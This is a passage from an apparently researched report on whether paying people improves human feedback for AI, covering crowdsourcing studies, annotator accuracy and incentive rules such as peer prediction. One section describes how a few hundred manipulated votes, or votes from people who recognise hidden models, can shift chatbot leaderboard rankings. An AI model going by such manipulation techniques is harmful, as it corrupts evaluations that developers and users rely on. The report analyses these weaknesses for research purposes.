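Other rewards have attracted submissions that weren't worth the time it took to read them. Every October the hosting company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, an event to encourage contributions to open-source software. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt to people who proposed four changes to projects on GitHub. Thousands of proposals were trivial, such as adding a word to a project's description, and maintainers had to reject them one by one. Within days DigitalOcean changed the rules to count only proposals to projects that had agreed to take part.

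A larger reward drew more junk contributions. The tea protocol, a scheme that promises cryptocurrency tokens to the creators of widely used open-source software, led people in 2024 to claim other programmers' projects as their own and to publish useless packages. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 such packages in npm, the main public library of JavaScript code.

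Even bounties that pay only for real flaws attract junk reports, because sending one takes little effort. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), maintainers mentioned low-quality or spam reports more than any other problem, and the curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool, ended its bounty because of them. In all these cases newcomers outnumbered the volunteers and took up their time. A site that paid for each vote on AI answers would encourage the same behavior.

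### Paid reviews

Online reviews are the closest of these cases to preference data, since both record opinions. Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms*, ran one experiment with a large Chinese clothing retailer and another on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Money brought in more reviews, but they weren't particularly long. Telling customers how many reviews others had written increased length more than money did, and combining the two gave the best results overall.

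Payment can make ratings more or less favorable, depending on who pays and who the offer persuades to review. Fradkin and Holtz, in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average. Guests with a mediocre stay often don't leave a review, so the coupon probably made the ratings more representative.

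Sellers on Amazon got the opposite result when they gave away products in exchange for reviews. In 2016 the site ReviewMeta analyzed 7 million Amazon reviews and found that reviews of this kind averaged 4.74 stars, compared with 4.36 for others. Amazon banned most of these deals soon afterwards. The reviewers may have felt grateful or hoped for more free products. Paid feedback about AI therefore seems safer when the payer has no stake in which answer people prefer.

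*Motivation of User-Generated Content* (Sun, Dong and McIntyre, 2017) provides the strongest evidence that payment can discourage reviewers who used to write for free. The total number of reviews fell after the online community it studied began paying small amounts for them. Members with few friends on the site wrote 1,400 percent more, but they had written so little before that this did not make up for a 90 percent drop among members with many friends.

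Bénabou and Tirole's signaling model predicts this pattern, because members with many friends had the largest audience and so the most to lose by appearing to write for money. The researchers did not assign the payment at random, so another change at the same time could explain the result, but only if it affected the two groups in opposite ways. Seeing other people's paid reviews doesn't seem to have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Mishra and others which suggests that people write more reviews after reading ones that earned someone else a reward.

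### When AI answers instead

Contributions can also fall on a site that doesn't pay contributors. Stack Overflow gives points and badges to people who answer questions, and AI companies have used the answers as training data. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could ask a chatbot instead. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) cites an early estimate that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 16 percent.

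Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, who made that estimate, published final results in 2024 that put the fall in activity at 25 percent within six months. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics than at programming. The decline has continued, and by May 2025 Stack Overflow was receiving roughly as few questions a month as in 2009, soon after it opened.

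Stack Overflow had not started paying for answers, so money did not cause this fall. Anger among volunteers did not start it either, since the site's moderators went on strike only in June 2023. Crowding out and substitution by AI both reduce total contributions, but they should affect unanswered questions differently. If payment had weakened volunteers' motives, questions would keep arriving and more of them would go unanswered. When people turn to AI instead, fewer questions arrive and willing volunteers have less to do, so restoring their motives would not help much.

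Gans built an economic model to find out whether AI could destroy the supply of human answers that it learns from. In the model, a question goes to one volunteer at a time, who can answer it or leave it for someone else. A volunteer is just willing to answer when

$$\alpha V + u - (C + \hat c) = \frac{\delta p}{1-\delta(1-p)}\,\alpha V$$

The left side is the payoff from answering, and the right side is the payoff from leaving the question to others. The terms are as follows:

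- *αV* is how much the volunteer values the existence of an answer, whoever gives it.
- *u* is the private reward for giving it, such as enjoyment or reputation.
- *C* is the effort that the question takes from anyone, and *ĉ* is the highest additional personal cost at which the volunteer will still answer.
- *p* is the chance that the next volunteer will answer.
- *δ* is the share of the value that remains after waiting for one more volunteer.

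If *αV* is 6, *u* is 2, *C* is 3 and *δ* is 0.9, and personal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, volunteers answer when their personal cost is at most 1.5. If AI then handles everything with a personal cost below 1, the next volunteer is less likely to answer what is left. There is therefore less point in waiting, and the limit rises to 2.1. Volunteers and AI together now cover personal costs from 0 to 2.1, instead of 0 to 1.5. Gans concludes that AI is unlikely to run out of training data in this way.

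That conclusion is about the range of questions that get answered, not how much people write. In the example, people used to cover a range 1.5 wide and now cover only 1 to 2.1, which is 1.1 wide. Their range always narrows as long as they still answer some questions, because they take on harder ones only if they expect less help from others. The model therefore predicts that people will answer harder questions but not more of them, much as AI developers now send difficult comparisons to people and leave the easy ones to AI.

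Evidence is mixed on the model's main assumption, that people take their easy questions to AI. Gans cites Gallea, who found that the remaining questions on Stack Overflow were more complex on average. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell similarly among experienced and inexperienced users, with no significant change in the quality of posts, so AI was replacing more than beginners' questions. Gans also acknowledges that the supply could still fail in two ways. A site funded by advertising might lose so many visitors that it closes, and volunteers might resent giving free training data to AI companies, which would lower *u*.

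An AI company could then pay for answers, with the payment replacing *u*. In the example, raising the reward from 2 to 3 increases the limit on personal cost by 0.56 without AI and by 0.46 with it. The limit rises by less than 1 because the payment also makes other people more likely to answer, which gives each person more reason to wait for them. Payment therefore has less effect than its size suggests, even though nobody's motives have weakened. Gans finds that the company would not pay enough to get some answers that are worth more than they cost.

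He also assumes that the company can check whether an answer is right, for instance by running the code, and pays only for correct answers. This would not work for opinions.

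## Do paid people judge AI answers more carefully or more honestly than volunteers?

Paid people seem to be about as careful as volunteers on easy tasks and often less careful on hard ones, mainly because the volunteers who take on hard tasks tend to know or care about the subject. Almost nobody has measured which group is more honest. Most studies used tasks with right answers, such as spotting planets in telescope data, so they could measure mistakes but not whether people reported their real opinions.

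### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that introduced or removed pay among volunteers giving AI feedback. An ideal experiment would offer payment to a random half of the regular visitors to a site where volunteers already compare AI answers, withdraw it some months later, and track how much and how well everyone voted throughout. Researchers rarely examine the effects of pay even in related work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which people made decisions with help from AI, and only 12 discussed the incentives' effects.

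The most reliable substitute is a randomized experiment in which everyone gets paid but some people also get a bonus or better instructions. Such experiments can show what makes hired annotators more accurate, but not how volunteers react to an offer of money. Comparing volunteers with paid workers on the same task addresses the question more directly, but people chose which group to join, so a difference may come from who they are rather than from the money. Comparing whole platforms, such as Wikipedia and a marketplace for small online jobs, is weaker still because the people, tasks and rules all differ.

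### Volunteers and paid workers on the same task

Volunteers on the website Planet Hunters look for planets around distant stars by drawing boxes around dips in graphs of the stars' brightness. A dip can mean that a planet has passed in front of its star and blocked a little of the light. For *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave some of the same graphs to 356 workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers knew the right answers because astronomers had added artificial dips to real data. They randomly assigned each worker to be paid by the box, by the graph or by the minute, and set the rates so that all three groups earned about $5 an hour.

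| | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1.25 | 66% | 52% | 50 |
| Paid by the mark | 1.90 | 64% | 49% | 28 |
| Paid by the graph | 1.38 | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| Paid by the minute | 1.35 | 71% | 50% | 35 |

Workers paid by the minute did about as well as the volunteers. Those paid by the graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Volunteers' marks were right less often than those of workers paid by the graph or the minute on the easiest graphs, but more often than those of workers paid by the graph or the mark on the hardest graphs, where the dips were hard to see.

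It is hard to say how much of this came from pay, because the volunteers used a different interface and tutorial, and their times may include answering extra questions. They also ranged from people who visited once to amateur astronomers who wrote their own analysis software.

The differences among the paid groups are more informative because the researchers assigned workers to those groups at random. Workers paid by the mark made 41 percent more marks than those paid by the minute, though both groups earned the same per hour. Mao and colleagues suggest that someone paid for each mark may "see" more dips in an ambiguous graph without meaning to cheat. This is the closest these studies come to evidence about honesty, and it suggests that paying more for one answer than another can bias people's reports even if they don't lie.

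Volunteers labeled images far more accurately than paid workers in a project on wetland loss in Louisiana. In *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (2022), Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues analyzed labels collected by the environmental group Healthy Gulf. Participants looked at aerial photographs and said whether each one showed a particular pattern, such as shoreline erosion. The majority vote of 835 volunteers agreed with experts on 89.6 percent of images. The majority vote of 156 Mechanical Turk workers agreed on 70.4 percent, only slightly better than the 67.1 percent they would have gotten by always answering no.

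Little of the gap is explained by the volunteers casting about nine times as many votes per image. When Gandhi and colleagues drew random samples of volunteer votes as small as the paid group's, the volunteers' accuracy fell only to 86.5 percent.

A second set of photographs gave a less clear result. Experts looked only at images on which the two groups disagreed, and sided with the volunteers 74.6 percent of the time. But always answering no would have been right for 75.9 percent of these images, so the volunteers may have done better mostly because they saw fewer patterns.

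The flat payment may have made the workers careless. Each got $1.30 to label as many images as they wished, and earned nothing extra for labeling more images or taking more care. They still labeled more images on average than the volunteers. Healthy Gulf had recruited many volunteers through environmental and science groups, whose members probably cared about the result.

### Who stays and who leaves

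Volunteers may also do better because the weak ones leave. *Quizz* (2015) describes a system that used online advertisements to find unpaid people who knew about a subject, such as medicine or music. It gave them a quiz in which some questions had known answers, to measure their competence, and others were ones the organizers wanted answered. People who did badly soon lost interest, while those who did well kept going, so the people who contributed the most were also the most accurate.

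The organizers then hired workers for the same kind of quiz, paying some 5 cents per question and others $5 to $15 an hour, plus a bonus for a good score. Most did little better than chance, but unlike the volunteers, they kept answering because they were paid. Even the best of them got only 68 percent right, and that worker's 40 answers contained about as much information as 23 answers from someone who is right 90 percent of the time.

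Paid workers took about a minute per question, while volunteers typically took less than ten seconds. In this case, the paid workers were not more careful in any useful sense. They were probably looking up or guessing at things the volunteers already knew.

Rewards other than money can also keep weak contributors around. When the site showed people a running count of their correct answers, they answered more questions, but the total information collected fell slightly, apparently because weak contributors stayed longer. Showing a score that accounted for accuracy avoided this. A site that shows volunteers a count of their votes on AI answers could have the same problem.

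Unpaid answers also cost money. The advertisements cost about 9 cents for each fact established with 95 percent accuracy, and 16 cents for 99 percent. According to *Quizz*, paid work of the same quality would have cost about as much.

Other comparisons fit the idea that volunteers do better mainly on hard tasks. Gandhi and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Krause and Kizilcec in which volunteers and paid workers labeled simple images about equally well, but volunteers did better at the more complex task of annotating websites. The volunteers labeled the images by playing a game, so the comparison wasn't exact. *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) summarizes earlier studies in which volunteers were often as reliable as paid workers, but slower and more likely to leave a task unfinished.

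Volunteers on public comparison sites have an advantage over hired annotators that is unrelated to pay, because they judge answers to questions they asked themselves. This can be fairly easy, whereas judging two chatbots' answers to a stranger's legal question is hard. A company can reduce this advantage by paying lawyers to judge legal answers, which is a very different policy from paying anonymous workers a few cents.

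### Clear rules and a reason to care

Small bonuses improve accuracy much less than clear instructions do. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 paid annotators to say which of 100 photographed building entrances a wheelchair user could get through. A third of the groups got precise rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. The others got incomplete rules, or only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the groups could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least 8 out of 10 randomly chosen answers were right.

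| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Precise rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |
| Bonus | 80.1% |
| Precise rules and bonus | 86.7% |

Precise rules raised accuracy by 14 percent over the general standard, while the bonus raised it by 2 to 3 percent. The bonus made a statistically clear difference only among people with precise rules. People who could earn it spent 27 percent longer on each image, so they tried harder, but the extra effort helped little when they didn't know what counted as a right answer.

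The bonus was large, but people could gain little by improving. Someone who is right 78 percent of the time has about a 62 percent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10. Raising accuracy to 80 percent raises that chance to about 68 percent, which adds about 18 pence to the expected bonus.

These results are evidence against the idea that money generally makes people careless. But Laux and colleagues chose a dull task and assumed that annotators had little interest in it, so there was little motivation for a bonus to crowd out. Precise rules are also unsuitable when feedback is meant to capture people's own opinions. If annotators must choose the shorter of two correct answers, their agreement shows that they followed the rule rather than which answer they like.

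Paid people also care about the purpose of their work. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers on Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that its work was helping researchers identify tumor cells, gave a second group no explanation, and told a third that its labels would be discarded. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image and gradually less for later ones.

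About 81 percent of the workers who knew they were helping cancer research labeled at least one image, compared with 76 percent of those given no explanation and 72 percent of those whose labels the researchers would discard. The workers who knew the purpose were also about 23 percent more likely than those given no explanation to label five or more images, but they weren't clearly more accurate. Workers whose labels would be discarded labeled as many images as those given no explanation but found about 7 percent fewer of the cells.

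A sense of purpose therefore affected how much work people did, and having no purpose at all made them less careful. Part of the decline in care may be due to selection, because people could leave after the warning, and those who stayed may have cared more about the money. The experiment still suggests that contributors could become less careful if a company lets them think nobody uses their work. This applies to volunteers too, perhaps more strongly, since they have no other reward.

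### Does pay erode the quality of data?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that AI researchers rely too much on money. In their account, annotators start with some interest in the work as well as the pay, but payment gradually weakens their interest in the work, so they look for shortcuts. Companies respond with more pay and stricter control, which makes the work feel even less like a choice. Dividing the work into tiny repetitive tasks makes this worse because people no longer see what they are contributing to.

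Their evidence is mostly from earlier psychology and from platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce valuable material. They cite the nursery school experiment on overjustification, in which children who expected a certificate also made slightly worse drawings than the others. They accept that small rewards can help people start something, but recommend recognizing contributors afterwards instead of promising them payment in advance.

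The annotation studies support only part of this argument. Workers paid by the minute did no worse than the Planet Hunters volunteers, and the £3 bonus did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that pay does not usually make people careless. The wetland and quiz projects fit the argument better, but selection can also explain their results. The paid workers had never done the tasks for free, so they may have had little interest from the start rather than losing it because they were paid.

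To test the cycle that Santy and colleagues describe, researchers would have to follow the same annotators for months as pay and control changed, which none of these studies did. A platform's data could also get worse because its best annotators leave for better jobs, even if nobody's motives change.

The argument is more convincing for tasks that nobody can check. Santy and colleagues point out that there is often no immediate way to tell whether an annotator thought about an answer or rushed it. Mechanical Turk workers know that employers can reject bad work, and that rejections make it harder to get other jobs. In the planet experiment, many workers stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough, and some feared rejection. A paid annotator who reports an opinion has less reason to fear rejection. Studies of checkable tasks may therefore make paid feedback on AI answers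 look more careful than it is.

As an alternative, Santy and colleagues suggest games that people play for fun while producing useful data. In the ESP Game, introduced in 2004, players described images and scored when their descriptions matched a partner's. They produced millions of image labels and helped Google improve its image search. The game didn't last, and Santy and colleagues know of no game that has supplied machine learning data for a long period. Zooniverse, the volunteer science platform that hosts Planet Hunters, has lasted much longer.

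Recognition after the fact also has a weakness, because it works as a surprise only until people learn to expect it. Some American blood donors who got unannounced gift cards may have come to expect them.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

A paid annotator can now have a language model do the work and still collect the pay. Santy and colleagues see this as a consequence of relying on pay, but give no figure for how common it is. They cite Veselovsky and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 percent of workers in a Mechanical Turk experiment had used a language model to summarize medical abstracts. In a later experiment on another platform, the estimate was about 30 percent. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut its use by about half.

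These estimates are old and are weak evidence about hired annotators in 2026. Chatbots are much better now, so workers have more reason to use them and researchers have more trouble detecting it. Companies that employ lawyers or doctors may also monitor them more closely than researchers monitor anonymous workers.

The temptation to use a chatbot probably depends on the task. Clicking on one of two answers takes less effort than pasting both into a chatbot, so a lazy annotator might as well guess. Writing an ideal answer, a list of criteria or an explanation takes much more work, so a chatbot is probably more tempting. This is a problem for anyone who asks for written reasons to discourage careless votes, because a chatbot can supply plausible ones within seconds.

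An annotator who submits a chatbot's judgment may do more damage than one who guesses, because guesses add noise while the chatbot's judgments share the biases of AI feedback. Those judgments also look careful and consistent, so a check for careless annotators would probably miss them. The developer then pays the human rate for a judgment it could have bought from an AI for a cent or two.

Volunteers have less reason to do this, since they can leave when they get bored. But there seems to be no good estimate of how often they do it. Someone who wants to influence a public ranking could also use AI to cast many votes.

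### Careless votes and dishonest votes

Care and honesty are easy to confuse because both affect whether a judgment is useful. An annotator who skims two answers and picks the one they like is honest but careless. An annotator who reads both closely and prefers A, but votes for B because they think the client wants B to win, is careful but dishonest. Paying people to spend more time would not correct that dishonesty.

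Suppose 55 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B. If 30 percent of voters click at random, half of their votes go to A, and A's total share is

$$0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.535$$

A still wins with 53.5 percent. The smaller lead is harder to detect, so the developer needs about 800 votes instead of 400 to be reasonably sure of it. Now suppose that everyone is careful, but 10 percent of voters always vote against A whatever they think. A's share becomes

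$$0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$$

A now loses with 49.5 percent, and more votes would not correct this. The closer the true contest, the fewer dishonest voters it takes to reverse it:

| Share who really prefer A | Share of voters needed to put A behind by always voting against it |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 73% | 32% |

The best chatbots are often nearly tied, so the first two rows are the most relevant to public rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing about 3 in 100,000 votes can change which models rank at the top of Chatbot Arena (now Arena). This is a worst case because the researchers chose the votes that mattered most, but someone manipulating a ranking also chooses votes on purpose. The paper also describes a study in which adding a few hundred manipulated votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. The site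 hides the models' names until people have voted, but attackers can often recognize a model from its answers.

Careless votes can change a ranking too. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulated apathetic voters on the same site and found that two of the three models tested could move by five places when 10 percent of the votes were apathetic. Neighboring models on a leaderboard may be almost tied and may have faced different opponents, so a little noise can change their order.

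The site doesn't pay its voters, so unpaid feedback is clearly not always honest. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* assumes that apathetic votes come from people with no incentive to take care, which is a reason to pay them. The adversarial votes it describes come from people with too much interest in the result. A small flat payment wouldn't remove that interest, but an organizer who pays voters often has to know who they are, which makes it harder for one person to vote under many names.

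### Answers without a settled preference

A careful, honest person can still give an answer that means little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much human feedback records preferences that people didn't have until someone asked. Political scientists have known about this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that people often gave almost unrelated answers to the same survey question at different times.

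Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two collections of human ratings. In one, called PRISM, some people had rated the same exchange with a chatbot more than once. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In an example of the second kind, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind at the time.

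The other collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7 percent of the pairs differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave the maximum rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version.

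Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, so the effects of inconsistency don't average out. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would produce a better AI model.

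Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Age, politics and other personal characteristics did little to predict who would be inconsistent. The sample was small, with seven pairs of requests and 100 annotators, but the results suggest that a bonus, which can persuade people to read more closely, can't draw out a settled opinion from people who don't have one.

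Paying for every answer may make this problem worse, since an annotator who has no opinion must still give one to get paid. A volunteer can skip the question, as most visitors to compar:IA do. Volunteer votes might contain a higher share of real preferences, though they would also come disproportionately from people with strong opinions. None of this research compared paid and unpaid people on the same questions, so this is a guess. A developer could reduce the pressure to invent an opinion by paying the same amount for "no preference".

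### Grading ordinary users

If developers could tell which users vote carefully, they would have less reason to pay people to be careful. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but the company can't stop mid-conversation to test that user with questions whose answers it already knows. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. Careful users should choose the better model's answer more often than users who click at random, who should choose it half the time.

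In their formula, the chance that a user chooses model A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the share of votes A would win if every user voted with full care, and *η* is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If *μ* is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose A about 37 times in 50. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 should choose A about 27 times, hardly more than the 25 expected from random clicking. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from many votes, and the developer keeps only the votes of the more attentive users.

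Cai and Li tested whether filtering out inattentive users improves training, using 400 simulated users who each cast 50 votes. A reward model chose the attentive users' answers, and the others voted at random. Cai and Li then trained a language model either on all the votes or only on those from the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive. In their main tests, the model trained on filtered votes beat its original version 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the model trained on all votes did. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and inattentive users looked alike.

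The method detects random clicking, not dishonesty. Someone who always votes for A because they like the company that made it would look attentive. But the filter would remove votes from someone who carefully and sincerely prefers the weaker model's style, because they would look careless. This could discard the unusual opinions that a developer hopes to get from volunteers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* suggests a similar method, comparing the rankings implied by each user's votes, but warns that careless votes are hard to tell from real differences in taste.

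### Arena and Yupp

Arena and Yupp both asked the public to compare AI answers, but only Yupp paid people to do it. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company. Its voters get free use of many models, while the company sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Arena reported in January 2026 that more than 5 million people used the site each month. Sales of evaluations had reached an annual rate of $30 million within about four months, and investors valued the company at $1.7 billion.

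Yupp opened in June 2025 with $33 million from investors. Users could spend credits on more AI answers or exchange them for money. The site closed in 2026.

The two companies differed in much more than pay, so comparing them doesn't show that unpaid feedback works better. Arena had a two-year head start and a ranking that AI developers already cited. That kind of lead tends to grow, because developers want their models on the best-known ranking and visitors want to try the newest models. Yupp had to build an audience while also paying for its feedback. Whether a start-up succeeds also depends on whether it finds enough customers and how much they value its name, not just on the quality of its data.

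Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how careful or honest paid and volunteer voters were. Showing both groups the same pairs of answers would have been a start, though it wouldn't have ruled out other differences between people who want credits and people who want to see which chatbot wins.

Payment also allows an organizer to choose who takes part. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models based on the judgments of 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Its organizers chose people of different ages, ethnic groups and political parties through the research platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Arena has to accept whoever visits. If the two rankings disagree, the reason could be that HUMAINE's participants are more representative, rather than that pay changed how people vote.

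Arena's size shows that a company can sell the results of unpaid feedback and still attract a large audience, but the sales may have discouraged some volunteers. Newcomers may have replaced regular voters who left, and a monthly count of users includes people who read the free answers and never vote.

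## Can payments be designed to reward honest feedback?

Economists have designed many payment rules that should pay people most for answering honestly, even when a question has no right answer. A few have worked in experiments with people, but nobody seems to have tried them on volunteers who compare AI answers.

It is hard to decide what the payment should depend on, because nobody can check a reported preference against a right answer. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) points out that an organizer who knew everyone's real opinion would not need to ask for it.

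### Flat pay

Most survey organizers pay everyone the same amount whatever they answer. This gives people no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth or to think. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a purely self-interested person paid this way would make no effort if effort were any burden at all. Flat pay therefore relies on people already being fairly conscientious, as the Planet Hunters workers paid by the minute seem to have been.

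### Test questions

Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know, called golden questions, and pay a bonus to annotators who get enough of them right. For preferences, these have to be pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If 95 percent of attentive people prefer the better answer in each pair, ten pairs are usually enough to distinguish an attentive annotator from someone who clicks at random and picks that answer half the time. If attentive people split 55 to 45, it would take several hundred pairs.

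In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find pairs suitable as test questions. On most of the six datasets, people chose as the model predicted in more than 90 percent of the cases where it was most certain. The test pairs should also look like the others. An experiment with 90 annotators compared such disguised pairs with conspicuous ones that contained an instruction like "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed either test did better on the remaining questions than those who failed, but the gap was larger for the disguised pairs. Disguised pairs therefore identify careful annotators better, though the experiment doesn't show that a bonus makes anyone more careful.

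Adding test questions helps less than one might expect. If annotators always made the same effort, the risk of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of questions. But annotators who know that a more precise test will reliably pass them can afford to relax until they are just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract, the variance in who gets the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to

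$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

where *n* is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Test questions detect inattention rather than dishonesty. Someone who wants a chatbot to favor a political party can answer the easy pairs honestly and lie about the contested ones. A bonus also can't give people knowledge they lack. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes poor annotation to exhaustion and lack of expertise rather than bad intentions.

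When feedback concerns facts, the developer can do better by checking some of the answers. Lehmann points out that even a small chance of being checked can make honesty the best strategy for contributors, if the reward for being right is large enough. A company could have a doctor verify one medical judgment in fifty and base the bonus on those.

### Agreement with other people

An organizer without an answer key can compare annotators with one another, most simply by paying them when they agree. Suppose a site pays an annotator 10 cents whenever their vote matches that of another annotator chosen at random. Someone who prefers the blunt answer, but thinks only 30 percent of people agree, expects to earn an average of 3 cents for voting honestly and 7 cents for voting with the majority.

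The image-labeling ESP Game had this problem. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species. Payment for agreement thus discourages people from contributing exactly the knowledge and unusual opinions that make human feedback worth buying. (Some people would stay honest by mistake, because they overestimate how many others agree with them.)

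Paying people for agreement works better when they expect the group they are compared with to be right. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, who asked 1,284 people to make forecasts and paid some of them for coming close to the predictions of a team of unusually good forecasters. These people were about as accurate as those who were paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Participants presumably trusted the team to be close to the truth, so an honest best guess was also the best way to match it. This could work for judging legal memos, but not for asking people which joke they find funny, because experts can't know another person's taste.

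### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people for how much their answers reveal about other people's answers, beyond what the organizer could have guessed anyway. A simple version pays two annotators when their votes on the same pair of responses match, and subtracts for matches between their votes on different pairs. Suppose two honest annotators' votes match 70 percent of the time on the same pair and 50 percent of the time on different pairs. At 10 cents per match, each earns 7 cents minus 5, or 2 cents a vote on average. If both always choose the left-hand response, their votes match every time on both the same pair and different pairs, so they earn nothing.

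This rule works against blind clicking but has two weaknesses when applied to preferences. If both annotators always choose the longer answer, they agree on every pair they both judge, while their votes on unrelated pairs match only half the time, so they earn 5 cents a vote, more than twice as much as honest annotators. Someone with unusual taste who agrees with others on only 40 percent of pairs loses a cent per honest vote and would gain a cent per vote by reversing them all. Honesty pays only if other people are honest too and tend to share one's opinions.

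Even when honesty earns the highest average score, it may not earn the most money. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) consider rules that convert scores into rewards, such as a bonus for anyone above a cutoff. A dishonest strategy with a lower average but more variable scores could have a better chance of reaching the cutoff. They propose a stricter standard, under which honesty must give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score. No earlier method met this standard without strong assumptions, but they designed one that does for questions with two possible answers, which covers most preference data.

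In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan try to address both laziness and lying. In their model, an annotator decides how much effort to put in and whether to report the result truthfully. They propose a rule that bases payment on agreement between peers, and three standards for the rule, concerning uninformed answers, truthfulness and effort. They hope to prove that the rule meets all three, but have not yet done so.

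Peer prediction may turn out to be more useful for AI models than for people. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), researchers use it to score models that answer the same question. Another model, acting as an expert, estimates how likely one model's answer *A_t* is, before and after seeing the answer *A_s* from the model being scored. The score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

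If seeing *A_s* raises the probability of *A_t* from 20 to 30 percent, the score is 0.41. These "payments" serve as evaluation scores and a training signal, so nobody has to explain the rule to human participants or worry that it will offend them.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a rule that protects minority opinions, the Bayesian truth serum. People give their own answer and also predict what share of others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

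$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

Suppose 40 percent of people choose the blunt answer, but the average prediction was 30 percent. Everyone who chose it scores ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. The other 60 percent chose the polite answer, but people predicted 70 percent, so they each score ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15. The blunt answer scores higher, even though fewer people chose it, because it was more common than people predicted. The average prediction is a geometric mean, and people also earn points for accurate predictions.

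This encourages honesty if people treat their own opinion as a hint about what others think. Someone who prefers the blunt answer might estimate that 40 percent of people agree. Those who dislike it will guess lower, perhaps 25 percent, so the average prediction will fall in between. The first person should therefore expect the blunt answer to be surprisingly common, even though they think it is the minority view. Someone who prefers the polite answer should expect the same of that answer. One of them will be wrong, but each can expect to do best by answering honestly.

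Weaver and Prelec tested this by asking people which names, products and terms they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist, so claiming to recognize them was a sign of exaggeration or carelessness. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the third with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each, while in the comparison group a random third won the same amount. The second, with 117 people, paid according to the score on each item and showed people their earnings as they went. In both, some participants also got a bonus for every item they claimed to recognize. The share of invented items that people claimed to recognize was as follows:

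| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 20% | 24% |
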